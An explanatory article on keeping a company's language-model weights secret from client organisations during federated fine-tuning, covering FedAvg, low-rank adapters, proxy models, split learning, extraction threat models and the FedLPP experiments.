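# Protecting a language model's weights from clients in federated fine-tuning

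## Federated fine-tuning when the model itself is secret

Federated fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to data that several organisations hold and cannot pool. Each organisation (a *client*) trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central *server*, which combines them. Google researchers introduced the general technique, federated learning, in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. For most of the field's history, "privacy" has meant privacy of the data. Language models have since become expensive commercial products, and some researchers now want to protect the model as well, so that the company that owns it can improve it on the clients' data without the clients ending up with a copy.

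Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization*, give the example used in the following sections. An internet company has spent heavily on training a language model and wants to turn it into a good medical model. Several hospitals have the patient records needed for this but will not release them, and the company will not release its model.

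Hospitals often have no choice but to keep patient data in-house. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study at Lausanne University Hospital, followed rules that barred external APIs and cloud services for patient data. Partly for that reason, it tested only open models, of 1 to 24 billion parameters, that the hospital could run itself. The company faces weaker legal constraints on sharing its weights, but it has a strong practical reason to withhold them, since nobody can recall the weights once a client has copied them.

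### What the company is protecting

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of nearly identical blocks. Text enters at the bottom as a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Each block transforms the vectors and passes them up, and the top of the stack turns the result into probabilities for the next word. Most of the computation inside a block is multiplication by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) counts six per block: four in the attention module, which moves information between words, and two in the feed-forward module, which processes each word separately.

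In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, the vectors are 12,288 numbers long. One attention matrix holds 12,288 × 12,288 numbers, about 151 million. Each feed-forward matrix is four times that size, and a single block holds roughly 1.8 billion numbers in total. Anyone who has these numbers and knows how the blocks fit together can run the model, alter it or sell access to it. The pretrained values in these matrices are called the model's *backbone*.

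Fine-tuning starts from the backbone and continues training on narrower data, here clinical notes. The training program takes a small batch of text, b, and computes a loss ℓ(w; b), which is high when the model with weights w gave low probability to the words that actually came next. It then computes the gradient ∇ℓ(w; b), which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Every weight takes a small step the other way:

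w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

where η sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is many repetitions of this line.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, spread this procedure over many devices. Their algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), works in rounds. With hospitals in place of phones, one round goes as follows:

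1. The server selects some or all of the hospitals and sends each of them the current weights.
2. Each hospital runs the update above on its own records, for one or more passes through them.
3. Each hospital sends its changed weights back.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more say to hospitals with more data.

If hospital k trained on nₖ examples and returned the weights wₖ, and n is the total number of examples, the new model is

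w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 notes, and return 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50 for one weight. The server stores 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.506, does the same for every other weight, and starts the next round from the new weights.

Averaging separately trained networks does not, in general, give anything useful. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks on different data and averaged the weights of each pair. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. The broadcast in step 1 gives all the clients the common starting point that the averaging in step 4 needs.

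It also gives every selected hospital the whole *global model*, meaning the backbone together with whatever the model has learned from the other hospitals. A hospital that drops out after one round keeps a complete copy of the company's original model, and one that takes part near the end keeps something close to the finished product. Zhu, Lv and colleagues (2024) object in *Promoting Data and Model Privacy in Federated Learning through Quantized LoRA* that FedAvg always gives clients access to the model that the server's owner means to commercialise. The basic loop is the same for large language models. *FISGuard* (2026), a paper on attacks against training data, describes federated fine-tuning as a server that distributes a pretrained model, collects updates and redistributes the new global model each round.

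None of this was an oversight in 2016. McMahan and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting what people type and photograph, and their method keeps the raw data on the device. A model that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard has to be on the phone anyway if it is to work there, so hiding it from the phone would have made little sense. The trouble comes from carrying the design over to a model whose owner normally sells access and never ships the weights. (Even the data protection is partial. The experiments in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) recovered training text from a federated global model, and larger models leaked more.)

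### Low-rank adapters

Sending billions of weights back and forth every round is slow, so federated fine-tuning of language models commonly uses a cheaper method, and the cheaper method can look like a solution to the secrecy problem as well. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues developed for ordinary fine-tuning, freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

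If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number such as 4. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added, but B and A contain far fewer numbers. For a GPT-3 attention matrix with r = 4, they hold 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 numbers, about 1/1,500 of the 151 million in W₀. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the backbone.

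Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each block and froze the rest, which cut the file saved for a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. In the federated version, the hospitals and the company would exchange those 35 MB each round. But the layer's output for an input x is W₀x + BAx, and a hospital cannot compute the first term without the original weights W₀. Hu and colleagues note that running the adapted model still takes the full 350 GB. The company would send the full model once, before the first round, instead of every round, but each hospital would still have the weights.

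### Why someone must hold both

Fine-tuning a secret model on private data is difficult because the gradient depends on both the weights and the data. Take a model with one weight w, which predicts wx when the input is x. If the right answer is y and the loss is ½(wx − y)², the gradient is (wx − y)x. The company knows only w and the hospital knows only x and y, so neither can compute the gradient alone. The same is true of a real transformer, where the gradient for any matrix depends on the input text and on the weights of other layers, above and below.

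So whoever computes the step must have both the data and the weights, or a stand-in for one of them. A stand-in for the data would be a set of records at the company that closely resemble the hospitals' records. Zhu and colleagues object that such a set rarely exists, and that a company able to acquire one would have less reason to federate. Most research therefore uses a stand-in for the weights. The server sends the hospitals a *proxy model*, a deliberately degraded version of the global model, which they use for training.

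The proxy has to stay close enough to the real model to give useful gradients, but the closer it is, the more it is worth keeping. In the one-weight model, let w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5. The true gradient is (6 − 5) × 3 = 3, so training should lower w. A hospital that holds the stand-in value 1.9 gets a gradient of 2.1, which is too small but has the right sign. With a stand-in of 1.5 it gets −1.5, and training would raise w. A large network may tolerate much more distortion than this toy example suggests.

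Two standard techniques for shrinking models can also make proxies. In *distillation*, one model learns to reproduce another's outputs or internal activations. For example, the company could remove some blocks from its model and then train the rest on public text to imitate the original. How much ability the proxy retains depends on how much the company removes and how long it trains what remains.

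*Quantization* stores the weights at low precision. In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, the server splits a matrix into small runs of numbers, divides each run by the entry with the largest absolute value, and replaces every result with the nearest value from a short fixed list. With two bits per weight, the list has four values, such as −1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The run 0.40, −0.10, 0.22, 0.05 then becomes 0.40, 0, 0.20, 0 after the scale is restored. A client that sees 0.20 cannot tell whether the original was 0.22 or 0.17, but it receives the largest entry exactly.

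*Secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol used in many of the same systems, protects the clients' updates from the server by letting it learn their sum without seeing any single update. In the basic construction, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the sum. This prevents the company from studying one hospital's update for traces of its patients. It does not limit what the hospitals can learn from the weights the company sends them.

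Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FedProxy*, describe the whole problem as a trilemma between the secrecy of the model, the privacy of the data and the quality of the result when clients' data differ. The arrangements on offer settle it in different places:

- The hospitals receive the full model, and the company relies on contracts.
- The hospitals receive a proxy, train it, and return changes that the company transfers to the real model.
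- The hospitals run a few layers and the company runs the rest, with activations and gradients passing between them. This is split learning, which Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose for owners who keep the full model proprietary, among other cases.
- Sealed hardware, which its own operator cannot look inside, holds the weights and the data together, at the hospital or at the company.
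- One side encrypts what it has, and the other computes on it without decrypting.

### How far anyone does this in practice

Federated learning is widely used, mostly on phones and with small models. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) list production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. They report that such systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, and that training models with billions remained infeasible on phones even with LoRA.

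Google has since changed its own system. Phones running its Gboard keyboard now upload encrypted training examples, which sealed hardware in Google's data centres decrypts and trains on (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). The phones no longer compute gradients, so they no longer need the model for training. Google made the change to give stronger and checkable guarantees about users' data and to reach more devices, not to hide the model from phones. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, making it several hundred times smaller than the language models in current research on proxies.

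Hospitals are further behind in adopting federated learning than the number of papers suggests. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, cite a 2024 review in which only 5.2% of healthcare studies involved real clinical application. The great majority were proofs of concept or simulations, often on a single dataset split to simulate separate institutions. The review *Federated learning in cancer imaging* found real distributed training in 6 of 68 studies. Medical language models follow the same pattern. The European project AI4EOSC topped a public leaderboard for federated fine-tuning in medicine with a fine-tuned version of Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which anyone can download, and it simulated the federation on one GPU.

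Research on hiding the backbone also uses public models. Fan and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and Zhu and colleagues tested theirs on two sizes of GPT-2. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means that a model with public weights stands in for the company's secret one. There is very little evidence from real use, and none of the deployments described here involves a proprietary language model that real clients fine-tune while its owner keeps the weights from them.

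The closest public example is in drug discovery. Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform to give biotechnology companies access* (2025) announced that selected biotechnology firms could use models built on research data that had cost Lilly over $1 billion, in exchange for training data contributed through a federated system hosted by a third party. According to Drug Discovery News, the program started with 18 models, including models for predicting small-molecule properties and assessing antibodies. The published descriptions do not mention a language model. Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, reports that partners run Lilly's models on their own infrastructure and send back only model updates. Lilly's announcement says that both sides' data is protected from direct exposure, but does not explain whether anything prevents a partner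 from copying the weights.

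## What a client can see and what counts as a leak

Whether a partner could steal a model depends on what the owner sends out and what the partner can do with it. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about these a *threat model*. Jin and colleagues want to protect the clients' data, so they treat the server as the attacker. They assume that it follows the protocol and knows every weight, but tries to reconstruct the clients' text. For a company with a secret model, the roles are reversed, and any partner hospital may be the attacker.

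### Who might take the model

The mildest attacker is a hospital that follows the protocol but saves everything the server sends. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) calls clients honest-but-curious if they train faithfully and upload accurate parameters but also try to learn more than they should. In that paper, the target is other clients' data rather than the model. The hospital can study the saved files for years after the project ends, and the server cannot detect this because the hospital sends exactly the messages an honest client would. Any technical protection therefore has to be in what the server sends.

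A free-rider joins only to obtain the model. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the idea for systems that reward participants with use of the final model, where a client without any data fakes its updates to collect the reward. The simplest fake is to return the weights unchanged. In the three-hospital example, the hospital that returned 0.50 would have been a free-rider if it had done no training and the server had sent out 0.50. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) proved that, under its assumptions, training still converges on average to the model that the honest clients would have produced alone, so the free-rider's fakes don't spoil the model it obtains. A server can easily spot a client whose weights never change, so the paper also presents fakes that add random noise to look like training.

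The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) points out that some free-riders have data and computers but withhold them. *FedThief* (2025) describes a more harmful variant, in which clients upload wrong parameters to damage the shared model and recompute the right ones locally, so that they end up with the better model. If the server sends only proxies, a free-rider receives no more than an honest hospital does. Free-riding matters because it lets more kinds of attacker join, including a competitor with no patients.

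Colluding clients gain from pooling the files they received only if the server sends different files to different clients. Xu and colleagues hide a new random selection of weights from each hospital in each round, so two hospitals may together hold more of the weights than either holds alone. A single hospital may also collect more of them by keeping its files from several rounds. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second mask, the same for every hospital, that is meant to stop any coalition from rebuilding the complete model. Fan and colleagues send all clients the same proxy, so pooling the files adds nothing, although the hospitals could still pool their records and their computers.

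A client may also break the protocol and send crafted inputs. These are most useful in split learning, where the server returns a gradient for every message. In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023), clients submitted random noise, or the same image once with each possible label, and used the returned gradients to train a copy of the server's layers. Such inputs can noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, by 2–3% when it was being trained from scratch. A client that trains a proxy gains less from crafted inputs, since it gets one new set of weights per round whatever it sends.

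The outside eavesdropper, who taps the connection, is the easiest attacker to deal with. *FedPoP* (2025), like much of the field, assumes secure and authenticated channels, such as those HTTPS provides. Encryption in transit doesn't protect against the other attackers, because the client has to decrypt the weights to train on them.

### What an attacker brings along

A client necessarily knows the architecture of whatever it runs. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the exact weights of its own layers and the architecture and loss function of the server's layers, but not the server's weights. This is reasonable for language models, most of which follow a few published designs.

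The hospital's own records would probably help it most in an attack. Li and colleagues tested attackers who had random noise only, similar images from another collection, or a small part of the real training data. A hospital in the company's project normally has the last of these. One of the study's most effective attacks used only that data and the layers the client already held, without requesting any extra gradients.

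A hospital can also use public text and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It could fine-tune one of these models on its own notes without joining a federation. A proxy that performs worse than that fine-tuned model has little value to a thief as a working model, however close it comes to the original.

Clients need a minimum amount of computing power to take part. In Fan and colleagues' test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each client fine-tunes a proxy of about 3.5 billion parameters, of which about 38 million are trainable. Anyone who can do this can also fine-tune the proxy further for private purposes. An attacker with enough hardware to pretrain a large model has less need to steal one, so it seems fair to assume that a hospital, or a competitor posing as one, has enough for fine-tuning and some distillation but not for pretraining.

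### Capability, parameters and the new skill

A company protecting its model may want to prevent any of three losses, and a method that prevents one may still allow another.

*General capability* is what the model could do before the project began, such as answering questions, summarising or following instructions. A client that obtains it can stop paying for access, and the company can no longer control how it is used. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers can monitor queries for malicious patterns, make outputs less precise and limit access. The provider can't apply these defences to a copy on someone else's machine.

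*Parameters* are the actual weight values. A partial set can be useful even if it runs badly or not at all, because someone who has it can train replacements for the missing parts instead of starting from nothing. If the weights are exact, they can also compute gradients through the parts they have, which makes it much easier to search for inputs that cause failures.

The *fine-tuned skill* is what the model has learned from the clients, here medicine. The company hopes to sell this skill, which may be hard to get any other way. Fraboni and colleagues note that a model trained on exclusive datasets can have very high commercial value. Because the skill is learned from other hospitals' patient data, leaking it can also leak that data.

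In Fan and colleagues' experiments, clients obtained the three to very different degrees. The proxy consists of blocks taken unchanged from the company's model, so with half the blocks removed, a client starts with exact copies of roughly half of Llama 2's weights. This proxy scored only 0.37 on average across eight test sets, against 0.50 for the full model, so the client had gained many parameters but rather little capability. A small model distilled from the company's outputs would instead have some of the capability and none of the original weights. After federated training, the proxy scored 0.64, well above the company's original model and not far below the finished one, at 0.70. On the four language-understanding tests among the eight, the proxy beat the finished model, 0.86 to 0.80. Fan and colleagues cite the weakness of the untrained proxy as evidence of protection, which is fair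 for general capability, but the clients still ended up with most of the new skill.

### Attacks prepared on a copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants to use the copy, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to practise attacks on it. An attacker who probes a commercial model through its public interface pays for each query and may attract attention, but one with a good copy can try millions of inputs in private and send the original only those that worked.

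A close copy of a model helps with several known attacks. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a model err, and many that work on a copy also work on the original. Membership inference estimates whether a particular record was in the training data, and it works better when the copy closely matches the original's confidence. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, also list the recovery of training data. Li and colleagues mention that a close copy can help an attacker choose the few bits in the original's memory whose corruption would ruin the model. A language model's owner would also worry about jailbreaks, inputs that get round a model's safety training, because a copy would make them easier to find.

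### How close a copy comes

An attacker who wants a copy for reconnaissance needs it to make the same mistakes as the original, while a thief only needs it to perform well. Jagielski and colleagues define three goals based on this distinction, which Li and colleagues adopt for split learning. Below, O(x) is the original's output on input x, and Ô(x) is the copy's.

- *Functional equivalence*: Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x.
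- *Fidelity*: the probability that Ô(x) and O(x) give the same label, when x comes from a stated distribution of inputs.
- *Accuracy*: the probability that Ô(x) gives the correct label y, when x and y come from the real task.

Suppose the model reads ten clinical notes and decides for each whether the patient needs urgent care, yes or no. The original gets eight right. Two copies also get eight right:

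| | Notes 1–2 | Notes 3–8 | Notes 9–10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | wrong | 80% | – |
| Copy A | right | right | wrong | 80% | 100% |
| Copy B | wrong | right | right | 80% | 60% |

A thief would be equally happy with either copy. An attacker looking for notes that fool the original would learn a good deal from copy A, but copy B would mislead them on four notes out of ten. A copy that got all ten right would have a fidelity of only 80%, because the original gets two wrong.

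High fidelity is difficult to reach by training alone. Even when Jagielski and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the original model's training images and random seeds, the copies agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of test images, because graphics processors do not repeat their arithmetic exactly. Li and colleagues consider functional equivalence too difficult to achieve in practice and measure only accuracy and fidelity.

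Exact extraction is stricter than functional equivalence because every weight in the copy must match the original. Jagielski and colleagues dismiss this as impossible for an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs. In many networks, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out, or reordering the units, leaves the outputs unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell from the outputs which version the owner has. This argument does not help a company that sends out proxies containing unaltered blocks, because the client already has the exact weights of those blocks.

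### What each arrangement hands over

The table shows what one client holds or sees in the main arrangements. The last row, in which the client does no training, is for comparison, since it is what every paying customer gets.

| Arrangement | What the client receives | What it never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Every weight, exact, in every round it joins | Nothing is held back |
| LoRA on a shared backbone | The whole backbone, exact, once; the adapters each round, exact or quantized | At most, the exact adapter values |
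| Layer-dropped proxy | The remaining blocks, initially exact; their trained versions each round | The removed blocks |
| Masked and quantized proxy | Most columns of each matrix, at low precision, with a new selection each round | The columns under the common mask; most exact values |
| Split learning | The first blocks, and in some versions the last; activations or gradients from the server for each batch | The weights of the server's blocks |
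| Outputs only | Answers, sometimes with probabilities | All weights, activations and gradients |

Split learning has two layouts, which differ in what they reveal. In Li and colleagues' layout, clients hold only the first layers. They send their activations and labels to the server, which computes the loss and returns a gradient, so the clients never see a prediction. But in a language model the label for each word is the next word, so sending the labels gives the server the text. Jin and colleagues therefore leave the last blocks with the client too. The hospital then doesn't have to send its words as text, but it can compute the model's full predictions for any input as long as the server keeps responding.

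In Jin and colleagues' protocol, the middle blocks stay frozen and training changes only the first and last ones. Every client holds those trained blocks, which contain everything the model learns from the federation. They do not work as intended without the middle blocks, so the company's protection depends on whether a client can build a substitute for the middle blocks.

### What the published methods promise

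The proxy methods use similar terms but have different aims. Zhu and colleagues designed FedLPP to prevent clients from obtaining a model that performs as well as the final global one. They assume that the backbone is open-source, which excludes a company that keeps its backbone secret. They protect the adapters, which hold the new skill, and count the protection as successful only if the global model beats the proxy on every metric they use.

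Xu and colleagues, several of whom also wrote FedLPP, criticise it on this point. Their method, FedQSN, is meant to prevent full exposure of the whole model's parameters and capabilities, including to clients that collude. This is the broadest aim of the three. They support it by measuring how far the proxy's scores and weights are from those of the global model.

Fan and colleagues claim the least of the three papers. In FedProxy, protection means less direct exposure of the backbone, and they expressly exclude "formal cryptographic or information-theoretic guarantees". The same disclaimer would apply to the other two methods, since their case for protection also rests on experiments, yet Zhu and colleagues write that their method "ensures" model privacy.

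### What a formal guarantee would have to say

A guarantee has to begin by defining the attacker's *view*, which is everything the attacker receives. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026), which is about protecting data, defines this as the joint view of all colluding parties and examines what changes if the server joins them. For its baseline, which relies on added noise alone, the same guarantee holds because the colluders see the same messages as before. For a secret model, the definition would have to cover all rounds and specify how many clients may pool their files.

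The guarantee must also specify the attacker's prior knowledge and computing budget, and define a successful attack in a way that somebody can check. Functional equivalence is a poor definition of success. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method does it efficiently for all networks. Accuracy or fidelity on a specified set of inputs is more practical.

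Let V be the joint view and K the prior knowledge, including public models and the attackers' own records. Let best(K) be the highest expected score that any attack within the budget could reach from K alone, and best(V, K) the highest it could reach with the view as well. A guarantee about capability or skill could then read

best(V, K) ≤ best(K) + ε

where ε is the most that taking part can add. If a hospital could reach 70% on a medical test with an open-weight model and its own notes, and ε is two percentage points, then no attack within the budget averages more than 72%.

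best(V, K) is hard to bound from above because it covers any attack the client could make. When researchers run a proxy as the client received it and report a low score, they have tested only one attack. That score is only a lower bound on best(V, K), because the client might score higher by training the proxy further, combining it with a public model or doing something nobody has thought of yet. An upper bound would need a proof about all possible attacks, and nobody knows how to give one for the capabilities of large neural networks.

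Guarantees about parameters are easier to obtain. FedQSN never includes the weights under its common mask in any message to a client, so the view contains no direct information about them, however many hospitals collude. One could state this precisely and prove it, but the proof would leave open whether a client can guess the hidden weights from neighbouring weights, which came from the same pretraining. It would also leave open whether a client needs the hidden weights at all, since it might train replacements on its own notes. No proxy that the server makes from the weights can provide strict cryptographic secrecy, where the messages reveal nothing about the weights.

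## Why exchanging only low-rank adapters does not hide the backbone

A server that sends out only low-rank adapters is still subject to this limit. It does not derive the adapters from the weights, but a client needs a model to attach an adapter to in order to train it.

### What a client needs to train an adapter

An adapted layer turns its input x into

h = W₀x + BAx

Let g be the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to h. If B changes by a small amount dB, then h changes by dB·Ax and the loss by gᵀ·dB·Ax. If A changes by dA, then h changes by B·dA·x and the loss by gᵀB·dA·x. The two gradients are therefore

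∂ℓ/∂B = g(Ax)ᵀ

∂ℓ/∂A = Bᵀg xᵀ

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so g(Ax)ᵀ is a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of g times the j-th entry of Ax. Every word in the training text has its own x and g, and the training program adds up the resulting grids. *PiSSA* (Meng, Wang and Zhang, 2024) gives the same formulas in transposed form.

For a rank-1 adapter with x = (1, 2), A = (0.5, 0.1), B = (0, 0) and g = (3, −1), Ax is 0.7 and the gradient for B is (2.1, −0.7). The gradient for A is zero because B is zero, so the first step changes only B. With a step size of 0.1, B becomes (−0.21, 0.07), and A can change from the next step on.

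W₀ is in neither formula. A client that somehow knew x and g for every word could train this adapter without ever seeing the matrix beside it. The trouble is where x and g come from. For an adapter in the twentieth block, x is the result of running the text through the nineteen blocks below. The vector g comes down from above. In a plain stack where layer j + 1 receives φ(hⱼ), with φ a fixed function applied to each entry, it is

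gⱼ = φ′(hⱼ) ⊙ (Wⱼ₊₁ + Bⱼ₊₁Aⱼ₊₁)ᵀ gⱼ₊₁

Here Wⱼ₊₁ is the frozen matrix of the next layer, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each g therefore depends on the frozen matrices of all the layers above and on the layer's own W₀, which helps determine hⱼ. The chain starts at the top with the error in the predicted next word, which the client can compute only after a full pass through the model. A real transformer has more parts than this stack, but the dependence is the same.

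Freezing the backbone thus spares a client from updating it, but the client still has to run it, or a substitute for it.

Most federated LoRA research gives every client the backbone. *FedSmoothLoRA* (2026) describes a standard set-up in which all clients share the pretrained weights and the server broadcasts only the low-rank matrices B and A. *FedRCA* (Chen, Jiang and Sun, 2026) tests a variant on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. In one configuration with ten clients, each client downloads 45 MiB of adapter data per round and merges it into its own stored copy of the model. At 16-bit precision, that copy is about 8 GB, roughly 170 times the size of the download. Communication figures in this literature usually count the data sent, so they give very little indication of how much of the model a client holds.

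### FedLPP: a public backbone and secret adapters

If the clients have the backbone anyway, the company can still try to protect what the adapters have learned, as Zhu and colleagues do in FedLPP. The method works as follows:

1. The server and the clients all obtain the same public backbone W₀.
2. In each round, the server quantizes its current B and A and sends the coarse copies to the selected clients.
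3. Each client attaches the coarse adapters to its frozen W₀ and trains them on its own records.
4. The client returns only the change, meaning the trained adapters minus the coarse ones it received.
5. The server averages the changes, weighted by the amount of data, and adds the result to its precise adapters, which never leave the server.

In step 2, the server scales each block of numbers by its largest entry, sign included, and rounds to a fixed list of levels. At two bits the list is −1, 0, 0.33 and 1. At three bits it is −1, −0.47, −0.21, 0, 0.16, 0.33, 0.56 and 1. A setting that the paper calls one bit has three levels, −1, 0 and 1, and so needs slightly more than one bit per value. The experiments used blocks of 256 numbers, but four are enough to show the effect:

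| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise value | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Divided by −0.30 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Client receives at "one bit" | −0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Client receives at two bits | −0.30 | −0.099 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Client receives at three bits | −0.30 | −0.099 | 0.141 | 0 |

Suppose a client receives 0.30 for the third number and trains it down to 0.27. It returns the change, −0.03, and the server lowers its precise value from 0.21 to 0.18. The rounding error affects the direction of training but does not overwrite the server's copy.

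Zhu and colleagues argue that the clients' gradients remain good estimates because quantization preserves the sign of every number. More precisely, quantization never reverses a sign, but it does turn small numbers into zero. This is a plausible reason for the method to work, but it is far from a proof because the sign of a weight does not determine the sign of its gradient. The evidence that FedLPP works comes from its experiments.

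### What the experiments found

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion). For three of the four datasets, the task was to turn structured data into sentences, such as writing a short description of a restaurant from its name, food and price range. For the fourth, it was to summarise dialogues. They trained for 100 rounds and compared the best global model from any round with the best proxy from any round.

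Averaged over the four datasets, the global model scored 34.60 on BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how far the wording overlaps with reference texts. The proxy scored 32.46, and federated LoRA without any protection scored 36.04. Protection therefore left the company's global model 1.44 points below unprotected LoRA and the clients' proxy 2.14 points below the global model. The global model also did better than the proxy on the other four metrics, which meets the paper's condition for success.

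The clients nevertheless ended up with a proxy that had 94% of the global model's BLEU score. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 without any adapter, so it is hard to tell how much of the new skill the proxy acquired. The clients have nearly all of what the federation learned if plain GPT-2 scores close to zero on these tasks, but roughly half if it already scores 30.

On the restaurant dataset, E2E, Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of bits, the number of clients taking part and the size of the model:

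| Setting | Global BLEU | Proxy BLEU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, "one bit" | 51.81 | 51.54 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 Medium, two bits | 54.93 | 52.05 | 2.88 |
| GPT-2 Medium, three bits | 54.62 | 54.97 | −0.35 |
| Five clients, all taking part in every round | 54.75 | 53.42 | 1.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 54.81 | 51.58 | 3.23 |

At three bits, the proxy scored higher than the global model on BLEU and on NIST, a related metric that gives more weight to rare phrases. It also scored slightly higher than unprotected training on both. The global model did better on the other three metrics, but the paper counts this setting as a failure and suggests that mild quantization may have removed noise.

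The gap between the proxy and the global model nearly vanishes at "one bit", so protection does not grow steadily as the bits decrease. Going from two bits to one lowered the proxy's score by about half a point and the global model's by more than three. The clients' updates were so poor at one bit that the server's precise adapters helped little. The two models tie on METEOR, another text-overlap measure, at 0.33 to two decimals, although the paper marks this setting as protected. The paper reports no error ranges, so a gap of 0.27 may well be chance.

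The row with five clients is probably the most relevant to the hospital example, because a consortium of hospitals would more likely include every client in every round. In that row, the clients came within 1.33 points of the company. In the first three rows, the server picked 5 of 25 clients each round, which resembles a fleet of phones. The result for GPT-2 XL is more encouraging for the company, but two model sizes on one dataset are too few to establish a trend.

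### The objection that the backbone still reaches the clients

Xu and colleagues object that FedLPP's clients must receive the backbone before training can begin, which exposes the company if the backbone is proprietary. They add that FedLPP covers only part of the parameters, and report a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the weights of its proxy and global models.

This criticism doesn't apply to what FedLPP does, since its backbone is already public, but it has some force against how Zhu and colleagues present the method. In their introduction, they describe language models as valuable intellectual property and promise learning "without requiring model owners to open-source their models". That promise holds only for an owner whose secret lies entirely in the adapters. This is true of a hospital consortium that builds on an open model such as Llama, but not of the company in the running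 example.

Xu and colleagues also reprint FedLPP's averages, but they give the unprotected baseline a BLEU score of 35.04, where Zhu and colleagues give 36.04. Three of the other four metrics also differ in a single digit. Xu and colleagues label the baseline FedAvg without mentioning LoRA, so it may be a different run, but the pattern looks more like a copying error. With the lower figure, FedLPP's protection would have reduced the company's BLEU score by 0.44 points instead of 1.44.

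### What adapters reveal by themselves

Suppose the company keeps its backbone private, gives the hospitals a substitute to run, and exchanges exact adapters with them. The hospitals then see the adapter matrices B and A as the federation trains them, and could try to infer the backbone's weights W₀ from them.

The first message contains no information about the values in W₀, because A is random and B is zero. If the real backbone produced any of the later updates, for instance because the company also trains on its own data, those updates contain some information about its weights through x and g. After one plain gradient step, B equals −η times the sum of g(Ax)ᵀ over the training text. Each of B's r columns is a different weighted sum of the vectors g, and each g depends on many layers.

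The size of the adapters suggests that such traces cannot reveal the whole backbone, though this is an inference and not a published result. Hu and colleagues reported adapters of 35 MB for GPT-3. A client that saved adapters of that size in each of 100 rounds would have 3.5 GB, or 1% of the size of the backbone. That is too little to determine the weights unless they are largely predictable from something else the client knows, such as a closely related public model.

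Adapters can, however, reveal which backbone produced them. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) joins all the entries of an adapter's products BA into one vector and measures the cosine between two such vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Two separately pretrained models arrange the units inside their attention modules in different, arbitrary orders and with arbitrary signs. If these arrangements are random and independent, the cosine between adapters from different backbones should be close to zero. For a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads and an update spread evenly over the heads, the paper's theory predicts a typical magnitude of at most about 0.0074. Two adapters trained separately on the same backbone and task start from a shared gradient, so their vectors tend to point in similar directions.

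To identify an adapter's backbone, Kawamoto and colleagues compare the adapter with reference adapters trained on each candidate backbone and choose the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity. The method worked reliably on seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and does not require running any of them. It needs reference adapters trained for the same task on each candidate, so an attacker cannot use it to learn about a backbone that nobody else has. It might reveal that a supposedly secret model is a lightly modified public one, since the attacker could train reference adapters on public models, but the experiments did not test modified backbones.

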